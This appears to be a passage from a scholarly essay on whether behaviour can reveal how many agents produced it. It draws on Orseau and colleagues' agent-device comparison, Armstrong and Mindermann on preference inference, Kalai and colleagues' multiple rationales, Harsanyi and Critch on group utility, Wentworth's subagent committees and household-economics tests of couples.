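Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, carried out a calculation of this kind for the related question of whether a system is an agent at all. They call anything else a device. A device description states how the system responds to each input, while an agent description states what the system is trying to achieve and works out its responses from that. For a falling stone, the device description is shorter, because if we said the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it wants to follow a parabola. For a thermostat, the two are about equally long. AlphaGo's policy network, a program that plays the board game go,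 responds to positions without planning ahead, but "it wants to win at go" is still a far shorter description than a list of its numerical settings.

The method takes a record of a system's inputs and outputs. Orseau and colleagues work out how probable the outputs would be if the system were a device, averaging over every device they allow, and call the result M_d. They do the same for agents, averaging over goals, and call it M_g. Starting from even odds, Bayes' theorem gives

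P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the most general version, the average weights each device by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits, and goals can be weighted similarly. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the experiments used small sets of devices and goals.

The experimenters moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its own last move and to what was in the cell in front of it. With 24 such situations and four possible moves, there are about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. An agent knew the whole grid and wanted to reach one balloon. It usually took a best step towards that balloon but, to allow for clumsy agents, took a different step with some unknown probability. The method classifies the triangle as a device or an agent according to which gives the shorter description of its path. The table gives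 the description lengths in bits, converted from the natural logarithms that Orseau and colleagues report.

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
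| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

Most of these verdicts match what a person watching would say. The method classified the roundabout triangle as an agent, even though it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there. It classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although an observer might be tempted to say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. A high probability means only that the other candidate did worse. The method gave the random path a 92% probability of being a device, but recording each step as a pure guess among four moves would have taken only 200 bits, fewer than either the agent or the device description.

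McGregor and colleagues question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems even in principle, since on their account every system behaves as if it had some goal. Orseau and colleagues decide beforehand which devices and goals to consider. That seems a reasonable way to get definite answers, but the answers then depend on which devices and goals were chosen.

### From one system to several

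The path with a change of balloon is most like the garden case. Orseau and colleagues handled it by allowing an agent to switch goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. A switch at step 19 among four goals then adds at most about 6.3 bits to the description, much less than treating every step towards the second balloon as a mistake would add. Without switching, the agent description of that path takes 132.9 bits, and the device description is clearly better.

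This is one agent with two goals. Nobody asked whether one agent had steered the triangle first and another had then taken over. If we added that hypothesis and penalized a change of agent as much as a change of goal, the two hypotheses would have exactly the same total penalty for every path. These agents know the entire grid from the start, so a new agent would know as much as the old one, and there could be no lapses.

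To extend the method to the number of agents, we would have to give up its assumption of a single, clearly identified system. For each number *k*, the hypotheses would have to specify the profiles of *k* agents, which parts of the behaviour each one produces, and what information can pass between them. The probability of *k* agents would then be

P(k | D) ∝ P(k) Σ P(h | k) P(D | h)

where the sum runs over all the detailed hypotheses *h* with *k* agents. The restrictions on information would do most of the work, for without them a team of agents and one agent with several goals predict the same thing.

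Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function (a numerical statement of a goal) from examples of behaviour, comes close to this. In 2012, Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim published a method that doesn't require the number of reward functions to be set in advance. As *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explain, such methods sort the recorded paths into clusters, one for each reward function, using a prior called a Dirichlet process. Under this prior, a new path joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of paths already in it, or starts a new cluster with probability proportional to a fixed constant. If the constant is 1 and there have been nine paths, the tenth starts a new cluster with probability one tenth. A new goal then adds about 3.3 bits to the description of the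 behaviour, and the method introduces one only when it shortens the rest of the description by more than that.

In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) combined the same idea with neural networks and found in three test problems that inferring the number of intentions worked better than fixing it beforehand. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) builds on Choi and Kim's method and makes the computation run in parallel.

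All of this work counts goals, however, and the number of goals can differ from the number of agents. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, note that several demonstrations may come from one expert doing different tasks or from different experts doing the same task. Given the rose record, a clustering method would find two reward functions whether there was one gardener or two. If two gardeners both loved roses, it would find only one reward function. Someone counting agents could start from these clusters, but would then have to ask whether what happens in one cluster's episodes informs what happens in the other's.

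### Goals and irrationality

Simplicity also has trouble identifying what a single agent wants. Suppose a gardener digs up roses every day. She may want bare soil and be good at getting it, or she may want roses and always do whatever serves that goal worst. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a preference for short descriptions can't determine which explanation is right.

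They split an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the agent's rationality and irrationality. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with an observed policy π when *p*(*R*) = π. The observer already knows the entire policy. For every policy, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three odd but compatible pairs:

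- The agent wants nothing at all, and its planner produces π whatever it is told to want.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it does what π prescribes, and its planner simply takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent loses 1 whenever it does what π prescribes, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair, known as its Kolmogorov complexity and written K. Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. A short program can apply its planner to its reward function to get π, and then wrap π up as any of the three odd pairs. Each of them therefore has a complexity of at most

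K(simplest pair) + c

where *c* is the length of the few extra instructions. The perverse gardener needs even less. Given any pair (*p*, *R*), we can define a planner −*p* that does with each reward function what *p* would do with its opposite. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives back the same policy, because the two reversals cancel, and the new pair costs at most a few more bits than the old one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would think reasonable, with human biases in the planner and human wishes in the reward, is considerably more complex than the odd ones. They note that human biases are detailed and variable (an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, for example) and that the long search for a simple theory of rationality has failed. These are good reasons to think the reasonable pair is complex,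 but they don't show that it is more complex than the odd ones. People's actual policy is complex too, and the shortest way to generate it might use their actual wishes and biases. A similar argument would suggest that simplicity can't help physicists separate laws of nature from initial conditions, since one could always put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and have a law that does nothing.

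The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair is the simplest, its mirror image is almost as simple, and no further observation could distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that penalising slow programs doesn't help either, because programs for the odd pairs can run almost as fast as the policy itself. They conclude that people who agree about what others want must be relying on shared assumptions about what counts as a sensible wish or a normal mistake. They call these normative assumptions.

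### Merging and splitting agents

Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss the number of agents, so what follows is an extension of their argument and not something that they prove. Let *H* be any hypothesis, with however many agents, that determines what happens in the garden in all possible circumstances. A short program can run *H* to find out what happens, and then describe a single agent whose only goal is that exactly this should happen. So

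K(best one-agent hypothesis) ≤ K(H) + c

A program can equally well run *H*, give the odd days' work to one agent and the even days' work to another, and describe each as wanting to do just what it does:

K(best two-agent hypothesis) ≤ K(H) + c′

The shortest explanation with one agent and the shortest with several therefore differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, however much behaviour we observe. The hypothesis with the partitioned memory was a mild case of this, since it turned an explanation with two gardeners into one with a single gardener by adding a fixed 25 bits.

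The extension is better supported than the original in one respect, because it needs no conjecture about which hypothesis is reasonable, but it depends more heavily on strange goals. The merged agent has a short description only because we let it have a goal that amounts to a program for its own behaviour. We could instead require that a gardener's goals be about the state of the garden, and that whatever she learns one day be available to her the next unless the description includes an exception, which makes it longer. Her lapses would then again lengthen the description of her as one agent, and enough of them would count against treating her as one.

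Restrictions like these are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and they seem good ones, because a goal that merely repeats what its owner does explains nothing. But they don't remove the tie between the hypothesis of two gardeners and that of one divided gardener, because we can describe the divided gardener without any strange goals. The analogy therefore holds completely if we allow every hypothesis that can be written as a program, but only where two hypotheses predict the same behaviour if we restrict ourselves to sensible profiles.

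The fixed number of bits depends partly on the language in which we write the hypotheses, not only on the garden. So it isn't a good objection that the number may still be large, even though twenty-five bits correspond to odds of over thirty million to one and scientists accept theories on much less.

### The choice of language

The length of the shortest description depends on which programming language we use. For any two languages there is a constant that limits how far they can disagree about any object *x*:

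|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c₁₂

The constant is the length of a program that translates between the two languages, and it can be as large as we like. In a village where everyone gardens in pairs, with one partner planting and the other clearing, people might have a short word for such a pair. Describing two gardeners in their language might take 40 bits, and describing a lone gardener with two goals might take 90. The villagers would start out convinced that there were two gardeners, on the same evidence that favoured one by 30 bits in our language.

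A language's bias does little lasting harm when the hypotheses predict different things. If each lapse takes 3 bits to encode under one hypothesis and none under the other, 100 lapses will cancel a 300-bit bias towards the first. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about predicting devices, where the bias of the prior soon fades as evidence comes in. But every observation takes as many bits to encode under the hypothesis of two gardeners as under that of one divided gardener, so evidence never reduces a bias between them, and the choice of language permanently decides which is favoured.

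To settle on a language that everyone should use, we would need to know what makes a language reasonable, which is a long-standing open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could build a language in which a favoured hypothesis has the description "0" and all its rivals have immensely long descriptions. They exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, like reversing a goal, add no more than some small number of bits, but they leave it to intuition how small that number must be.

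The comparison between agents and devices has the same problem. In a general enough language, one can turn any agent into a device by adding a program that works out what the agent would do, so the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising computing time too, which would count heavily against the device description of a clever agent. But their scheme doesn't penalise an agent description for the computing time spent on planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of a goal twice. This is sensible, but another observer could reasonably choose a different factor, and nothing in the system's behaviour would show who was right. They accept this and describe their probabilities as subjective.

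### Evidence or convenience

Even if we agreed on a language, we would need a reason to think that shorter descriptions are more likely to get the number of agents right. David Lewis saw a presumption in favour of hypotheses with fewer kinds of thing, but not of those with fewer things of a given kind. Daniel Nolan disagreed, citing the neutrino. When atomic nuclei turned out to lose energy in beta decay, Wolfgang Pauli proposed that each decay releases an unseen particle. A million particles with a millionth of the energy each would have fitted the data at the time, but it was surely rational to suppose there was only one, and later work confirmed Pauli's proposal.

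Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, discuss this example in reply to Robert Rupert. Rupert argued that we can always explain what a company does by its employees' mental states, so it is simpler not to give the company any of its own. Sprevak and Statham answer that beliefs and intentions are the same kinds of state in a company as in a person, so a group mind adds no new kinds. They argue that it doesn't increase the number of states either. A woman who believes that her house has six rooms also believes that it has fewer than seven, fewer than eight, and so on without end. If the employees already have infinitely many beliefs, adding the company's beliefs makes the total no larger.

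That second reply proves too much, because the same reasoning implies that it is no less simple to suppose every employee has a second mind that never does anything. Counting beliefs is therefore a poor way to measure simplicity. Description length avoids this problem, because one short statement about six rooms covers all the beliefs that follow from it, while a second, idle mind would take extra bits to describe and save none.

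Sprevak and Statham make a better argument about the length of explanations. Suppose a company's staff look something up on a hard drive. To explain this through individuals, we would have to say how the information is stored, who read it, what she made of it and whom she told. If the company is itself an agent, we can say that it remembered. If a profile takes 40 bits, as in the garden example, adding one for the company would be worthwhile if it shortened our explanations of everything the company does by more than 40 bits in total. But a profile saves bits only where it lets us leave details out, and someone who wants to predict which employee will open which file still has to state them all.

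Nolan's best argument for preferring fewer things is that the preference has worked well in the past. For agents, we can check this only where we have another way to count them. If a newspaper gets angry letters under two names, in the same style and with the same spelling mistakes, the shortest explanation is that one person wrote them all, and a visit to the address might confirm it. The lapses in the garden are ordinary evidence of this kind. They suggest that what somebody learns on odd days can't guide the work on even days, and an investigator could confirm that by following whoever does the work or by examining a brain.

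If a single body does all the work, no such visit would settle whether to speak of two gardeners or of one with a partitioned memory. On the causal-system view, the partition is the reason to count two agents, so the 25-bit rule and the second profile are two ways of stating the same fact. On Rovane's view, we would have to show the odd-day gardener a note from the even-day one and find out whether she feels bound to reconcile its reasons with her own. A pluralist would say that the divided gardener and her two halves are all agents, and that the shorter description is only more convenient. Only a follower of Dennett could decide by counting bits, and a near tie would then be one of the cases he left indeterminate.

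Looking inside an agent can settle some questions that its behaviour leaves open, but it also requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a very strong hand. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and be judging her chances by his confidence. Inspecting her algorithm would show which is true, provided that the part labelled as an estimate of the cards really is one. Someone who found two stores of memories in a gardener's head would also have to show that they were memories, and that each guided the gardener's work only on its own days, before counting agents.

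## When the choices of several agents look like those of one

Economists who study decisions usually have only a record of what was chosen and what else was available. The record may come from one person, a couple or a committee. Whether the choices fit a single ranking of the options does not reliably show whether one agent or several made them.

### How many rankings a set of choices needs

In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes explains both orders. The diner violates a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that if she picks a dish from a menu, she still picks it when other dishes are removed.

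In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) ask for the fewest rankings that can explain choices like these. Each ranking, called a rationale, orders all the options from best to worst, without ties. A set of rationales explains someone's choices if, for every possible menu, at least one of them ranks the chosen option above everything else on that menu.

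Suppose the diner also prefers either steak or chicken to frog's legs when she chooses between two dishes. Two rationales are enough. The table shows the best available dish according to each.

| Menu | Her choice | Chicken, then steak, then frog's legs | Steak, then chicken, then frog's legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak, chicken | Chicken | Chicken | Steak |
| Steak, frog's legs | Steak | Steak | Steak |
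| Chicken, frog's legs | Chicken | Chicken | Chicken |
| All three | Steak | Chicken | Steak |

There are 24 ways to choose from these four menus. Six of them fit a single ranking, and the other 18 need two. Kalai and colleagues prove that choices among *N* options never require more than *N* − 1 rankings, so choices among three dishes never require more than two.

Their proof starts with any option *b* that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. Each of the other options gets a ranking that puts it first and *b* second. If she chooses something other than *b* from some menu, the ranking that puts that option first explains her choice. If she chooses *b*, the menu isn't the full one, so it lacks at least one other option. In the ranking that puts a missing option first, *b* is the best available option, so that ranking explains her choice.

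For the diner, with chicken as *b*, this gives the rankings "steak, chicken, frog's legs" and "frog's legs, chicken, steak", which explain all four of her choices just as well as the rankings in the table do. So even when we know that the smallest number is two, we don't know which two, or whether they include a lover of frog's legs who never gets any.

Kalai and colleagues also show that as the number of options *N* grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that need fewer than *N* − 1 rationales, or rankings of the options, tends to zero. If someone picked a dish at random from every menu that could be made from 30 dishes, explaining their choices would almost certainly take 29 rationales. That many rationales explain hardly anything, whereas an explanation with two or three would be impressive, for much the same reason that a short description of noisy data is.

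Even when a few rationales can explain a set of choices, there may be more or fewer agents than rationales. Amartya Sen suggested that the diner learns something from the menu. A kitchen that can cook frog's legs can probably cook a good steak, so a single person who wants the best meal will change her order when she sees them on the menu. A husband and wife with the same tastes who take turns ordering are two agents, but one rationale is enough to explain their choices.

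Sen also described a guest at tea who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to seem greedy. She follows one simple principle, but if we rank slices only by size, explaining her choices among *N* slices takes log₂ *N* rationales, rounded up, which is three for eight slices and ten for a thousand. Explaining the choices of a voter who always supports the median candidate on a left-right scale takes even more. With 100 possible candidates, it takes at least 41 rationales and perhaps as many as 91.

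Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed rationales, one favoring the left and one the right, might better explain the voter's choices if he balances them each time. Their method can't find this explanation because it allows only one rationale per choice. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* covers models in which several utility functions jointly determine each choice. Under certain assumptions about how these functions, or "reasons", combine, no more than five are needed for every "mistake", except in special cases.

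Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude, and note that the two rationales for the diner are appealing partly because it is easy to say when each applies. If we needed a long list of menus to say which rationale applied, the two rationales would explain very little. The same is true when we count agents, so anyone who proposes that two people took turns should also say whose turn it was.

### Groups that maximise a single sum

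People who decide things together often compromise instead of taking turns, and then they can look exactly like one person. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about when this happens. Suppose that each member of a group maximises expected utility, meaning that she weighs how much she values each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose that the group's choices also fit some utility function in this way, that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that whenever all the members are indifferent between two options, so is the group. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members', give or take a constant:

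W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Suppose Ana and Ben share a garden. Ana values a bed of roses at 10 and a bed of vegetables at 0, Ben values them the other way round, and each values a mixed bed at 7. If they average their values with equal weight, roses and vegetables each score 5 and the mixed bed scores 7, so they plant a mixed bed. Carla, who gardens alone and values the three beds at 5, 5 and 7, also plants a mixed bed. Her choices would still match theirs if a blight ruled out mixed beds, or if the seed merchant offered only gambles over which packet of seeds they get.

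We can't tell from these choices how many people made them. The scores 5, 5 and 7 could come from one person, from Ana and Ben, or from a village of forty people whose tastes average to the same scores.

The sum has to be a plain weighted one because groups can use lotteries. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives a short geometric argument for a related result. Each plan open to Ana and Ben is a point on a graph, with her expected utility on the horizontal axis and his on the vertical axis. Since they can use a lottery to choose between any two plans, every point on the line between two available points is also available, so the available points form a convex region. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan would make both of them better off. Such a plan lies on the upper right edge of the region, where a straight line can touch the edge without cutting through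 the region. The slope of that line gives the weights, and the plan maximises the sum with those weights.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group may care about fairness in a way that no weighted sum captures. Suppose Ana and Ben have one rose bush between them and value it equally. A sum that gives them equal weight scores giving the bush to Ana the same as tossing a coin for it, but many people would insist on the coin. A group that strictly prefers the coin toss to giving the bush to either person isn't maximising expected utility over who gets it, so its choices don't match those of Harsanyi's single agent. They may still match those of another single agent, such as the mother Mark Machina later described, who has one treat and two children and prefers to toss a coin for the same reason.

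### When the members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result assumes that the members assign the same probabilities. Critch studies what happens when they don't. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red on the robot's camera and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob has these probabilities reversed. Each knows what the other thinks, and neither is inclined to change their mind.

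They could tell the robot to split the cake, which is worth 20 to each. But suppose they tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

and Bob, by his own probabilities, also expects 27. So both prefer this plan, which is really a bet on the tint.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving her the cake scores 30*r*, giving it to him scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. The tint doesn't affect these scores, so for any *r* between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. For higher values, it always gives the cake to Alice, and for lower ones, to Bob. At the two borderline values, the robot could use the tint to break a tie, but Critch finds that at least one owner still expects less than 27.

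What the robot needs is weights that change with what it sees. Critch proves that a plan is Pareto optimal for people with different beliefs only if it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the robot's observations:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability given to what happened

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

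These shifts can be extreme. Suppose the robot divides 50 cakes, Alice and Bob never revise their odds, and 30 of the cakes look red. Each red cake multiplies Alice's relative weight by nine and each green one divides it by nine, so her weight ends up 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times Bob's. To someone who began watching at that point, the robot would seem to serve a single agent who wants cake for Alice.

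The bet may be unwise. Whatever tint the camera shows, the values that Alice and Bob get add up to 30, whereas splitting the cake would have given them 40 in total. The bet looks better to both only because they disagree, so at least one of them is too optimistic. The case for the bet depends heavily on Critch's assumption that they know each other's views and still disagree. As he notes, if Alice thought that Bob had seen something she hadn't, she would have reason to move towards his opinion, and she might trade away some of her influence over the robot to learn what he knows.

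A robot with shifting weights still matches a single agent, though no longer one whose goal is a fixed compromise between Alice's and Bob's. The agent it matches is stranger, and Critch's proof depends on constructing it. This agent considers two possibilities equally likely. In the first, cakes tend to look red and Alice's enjoyment is what matters; in the second, cakes tend to look green and Bob's enjoyment is what matters. When the agent sees a red cake, it becomes 90% confident in the first possibility by ordinary Bayesian updating and gives the cake to Alice.

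Such an agent treats a fact about colour as evidence about whom it ought to please, which philosophers often regard as confusing "is" with "ought". But Critch observes that many people feel they have discovered answers to moral questions by looking at the world, and that someone who was unwittingly balancing several outlooks might feel the same way. An interpreter who finds the single agent's outlook bizarre has a reason to attribute the choices to two agents who made a bet instead. Since the choices are the same either way, that reason depends on the interpreter's view of which beliefs and goals are sensible.

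### Committees with vetoes

A utility function gives every option a number, so it either ranks one of any two options higher or ties them. Real preferences can have gaps. Suppose someone refuses to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom for a pepperoni. She might be indifferent and not want the bother. To test this, we can add a few olives, which she likes, to whichever pizza we offer her. If she is indifferent, she should now accept the swap. If she still refuses in both directions, she is not indifferent but has no settled preference between the two toppings, and economists call her preferences incomplete.

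John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) treats such a person as a committee. One member prefers pepperoni, another prefers mushroom, and each can veto any swap, so the committee keeps whichever topping it has. Each member has what Wentworth calls a weak utility function, which assigns numbers that agree with all the preferences the person does have. Suppose she prefers both toppings together to either alone, and either alone to a plain pizza. One member's function could give plain 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3, while the other's swaps the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom. The committee then trades a plain pizza for whichever topping someone offers first, and won't trade again until someone offers both.

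The committee's final holdings therefore depend on the order of the offers, but nobody can exploit it. Exploiting an agent here means leading it through a series of swaps, each of which it accepts, that returns it to where it began with less money. The committee accepts only swaps that make all its members better off, so no such series exists.

Wentworth originally wanted to know what the world's financial markets maximise. A market whose traders each maximise their own utility can be impossible to exploit, but he argued that the market as a whole has no utility function, because its implied preferences depend on the path it has taken. He then argued more generally that any system that can't be exploited and has incomplete preferences can be viewed as a market or committee of agents who each maximise utility.

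An agent that we can view as a committee may not have any members. Someone who has never tasted mushrooms might refuse both swaps because she hasn't worked out what she thinks of them, and someone else might just be attached to whatever is on her plate. Even when there is a real committee, it may be much larger than the smallest one that would make the same choices. If an agent has no preferences among a hundred toppings, a committee of two is enough to match its choices. One member ranks the toppings in some order and the other ranks them in reverse, so one of them opposes every swap. A real committee of a hundred, each with a different favourite, might behave identically.

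*Why Not Subagents?* (2023) returns to the idea and raises a problem for it. If the members can make deals in advance, they may bargain their vetoes away. Suppose that Ana and Ben's committee has a bed of roses, and a nursery will offer tomorrow to replace them with either lavender or tulips, with equal chances. Compared with keeping the roses, lavender would be worth 3 more to Ben and 1 less to Ana, and tulips would be worth 3 more to Ana and 1 less to Ben. If each keeps a veto, Ana blocks the lavender and Ben blocks the tulips, and neither gains anything. If they agree today to accept whatever the nursery offers, each expects to gain

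½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1

So Ana and Ben both sign. From then on the committee ranks lavender and tulips above roses, as it would if it maximised the sum of their utilities. Its preferences no longer have a gap, and the two of them again look like Harsanyi's single agent.

This is a good argument about real committees whose members can make binding agreements before they know which offer is coming, but it is weaker for a single person with incomplete preferences. The deal appeals to Ana and Ben because each values the possible gain at three times the possible loss. Someone who can't compare roses with lavender or tulips may be unable to put numbers on her gains and losses, and then she may also be unable to compare keeping the roses with a gamble between the other two. Supporters of the argument would answer that if she would pay for the gamble however her preferences were reasonably filled in,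 she should commit to it in advance. Whether she would pay for it depends on her preferences about gambles, which her refusal of the two swaps doesn't reveal.

Choices could still provide some evidence about which kind of agent we are dealing with. An agent that has room to bargain but doesn't may be a committee whose members can't trust each other, or one person who hasn't made up her mind. Offering a trustworthy way to commit might distinguish the two.

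### Couples and single people

We know how many people are in a household, so we can check whether we can infer that number from the household's choices. The traditional model in economics, called the unitary model, treats a household as if it were one decision-maker with one utility function. Its main rival, the collective model, gives each member a utility function and assumes only that the outcome is efficient, meaning no other way of spending the money would make one member better off without making another worse off.

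The unitary model implies a symmetry in how purchases respond to prices. Suppose the price of coffee rises by a penny, and we give the household just enough extra money to leave it as satisfied as before. It will probably buy somewhat more tea. Now suppose instead that tea goes up by a penny, with similar compensation, and see how much more coffee the household buys. For a single maximiser, the two changes must be equal. If Sᵢⱼ is the compensated change in purchases of good *i* per unit rise in the price of good *j*, then

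Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ

for every pair of goods. This is far from obvious, but it follows from thinking about the least money needed to reach a given level of satisfaction. If a household buys three packets of tea and tea rises by a penny, it needs about three pence more, so the amount of tea it buys is the rate at which this minimum cost rises with the price of tea. The effect of coffee's price on tea is then a second derivative of the minimum cost, taken with respect to the two prices, and so is the effect of tea's price on coffee. The order of differentiation makes no difference.

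With two people, prices can also affect who gets their way. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, show that an efficient couple's responses must have the form

Sᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ + uᵢvⱼ

where A is symmetric. As long as the balance of power stays fixed, the couple maximises a weighted sum of utilities and behaves like one agent, which accounts for A. The number vⱼ measures how much the price of good *j* shifts the balance, and uᵢ measures how such a shift changes purchases of good *i*. Suppose that with the balance fixed, a penny on wine would raise purchases of clothes by 2 units, and a penny on clothes would raise purchases of wine by 2. If dearer wine also shifts power towards the partner who likes clothes, purchases of clothes might rise by 3, while the effect of dearer clothes on wine stays at 2. The symmetry has gone, but only in the limited way that one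 shifting balance allows. In the language of matrices, the couple's table of responses is a symmetric matrix plus a matrix of rank one.

A household with *k* decision-makers has *k* − 1 balances that can shift, so the extra matrix can have a rank of up to *k* − 1. In principle, this lets us infer a minimum number of decision-makers from purchases alone. If an efficient household's responses needed an extra matrix of rank two, two people with stable tastes couldn't have produced them. Purchases can't set a maximum, because any number of people whose balance never shifts will satisfy full symmetry.

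Browning and Chiappori tested these conditions on a series of Canadian household spending surveys. The data for people living alone were consistent with symmetry, but the data for couples weren't. If a couple acted as one decision-maker with a single budget, their spending wouldn't depend on which partner received the money. Couples failed this test, called income pooling, as well. Their data were consistent with the weaker conditions for two people.

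This is close to the best indirect evidence we could get for a second decision-maker, because the same test gave different results for single people and for couples. But economists have to assume a mathematical form for demand to estimate how purchases respond to prices, and the wrong form could make the symmetry fail even in a household with one decision-maker. The results for single people are a partial check on this, but a form that suits them might not suit couples.

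### Tests without a formula for demand

One can avoid that assumption by looking for purchases that directly contradict each other. Suppose that in one week bread costs £1 and wine £2, and a household buys one loaf and two bottles for £5. Two loaves and one bottle would have cost £4, so the household seems to prefer what it bought. The next week the prices are reversed, and it buys two loaves and one bottle for £5, although one loaf and two bottles would have cost £4. The two purchases can't both maximise the same utility function if having more of each good is always better. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that arise across longer chains of purchases.

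A couple could produce this contradiction if the partner who likes wine did the shopping in the first week and the partner who likes bread did it in the second. Any two shopping trips can be explained this way, so two trips can never show that a couple is inefficient. *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) found that showing inefficiency takes at least three goods and three observations. Say we know that Ana prefers the March shopping to the May shopping, and that Ben prefers the April shopping to the May shopping. If in May they could have bought everything from both March and April for less than they spent, their May shopping was inefficient, since both would have been better off.

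In *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (2009), the same three economists applied these tests to households in the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey. They had eight observations of each household between 1994 and 2003, covering 21 kinds of goods from potatoes to car fuel. They tested each household separately, so they did not have to assume that different people have the same tastes. All 108 single people passed the one-agent test. Of the 148 couples, 31 failed it, but all 148 passed the test for efficient couples.

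They also tried intermediate explanations, in which one partner controls a fixed share of the spending and the other controls the rest, but the two can swap shares between surveys. If both shares are 50%, the test is equivalent to the one-agent test. To see how demanding each test was, they simulated households that spend at random. The last column of the table shows how many of 148 couples would fail each test at the failure rates from those simulations.

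| Shares of the two partners | Couples that failed | Failures expected from random buying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 31 | 19 |
| 49.5% and 50.5% | 19 | 17 |
| 49% and 51% | 16 | 15 |
| 47% and 53% | 5 | 9 |
| 45% and 55% | 1 | 6 |
| 40% and 60% | 0 | 3 |
| 0% and 100% | 0 | fewer than 1 |

The bottom row provides almost no evidence for the collective model. If one partner may control everything and the partners may trade places at any time, almost any pattern of spending passes, including a random one. The row for shares of 40% and 60% provides better evidence. No real couple failed that test, whereas at least one simulated couple failed in 96% of the simulated samples. Cherchye and colleagues give more weight to this kind of comparison, which treats the sample as a whole, and acknowledge that the tests rarely detect an individual household that buys at random.

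The top rows are more puzzling, because real couples failed the one-agent test more often than random buyers would have. Of the 31 couples that failed, 12 passed when the shares were allowed to differ by one percentage point, so many of the contradictions must have been very small. Each observation covered only a week's purchases, and the prices were regional averages, so some of the failures may come from errors in the data. But the data for single people were of the same kind, and none of the 108 failed. If the test was as demanding for them as for couples, random buying would have produced about 14 failures, so the fact that there were none is evidence that errors don't fully explain the couples' results.

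Cherchye and colleagues interpret the failures as shifts in bargaining power. In seven of the couples that failed, the purchases before a certain point fit one utility function and the purchases after it fit another, which could mean that one partner gained influence. But a couple who both gave up meat in 1998 would produce the same pattern, and so would one person whose tastes had changed. Because the single people's purchases were consistent with stable tastes, the researchers assume that the couples' tastes were stable too. That is reasonable, though living with someone may change what a person likes.

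When a household fails the one-agent test, we can conclude that no single, unchanging utility function explains its purchases. The household could be two people whose influence varies, or one person who changed her mind or made mistakes. When a household passes, we learn even less about how many agents it contains. Each of the 117 couples who passed may have looked like one agent simply because the balance of influence between the partners didn't change enough to show up in eight weeks of shopping.

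Economists who use the collective model start with two people and ask whether the purchases are consistent with that, rather than inferring the number from the data. In *The Economics of the Family*, Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) note that the choice between household models depends partly on methodological principles, and that one can fault the unitary model for departing from the principle that economic explanations should begin with individuals. An economist who holds that principle would prefer the collective model even if every couple passed the one-agent test.

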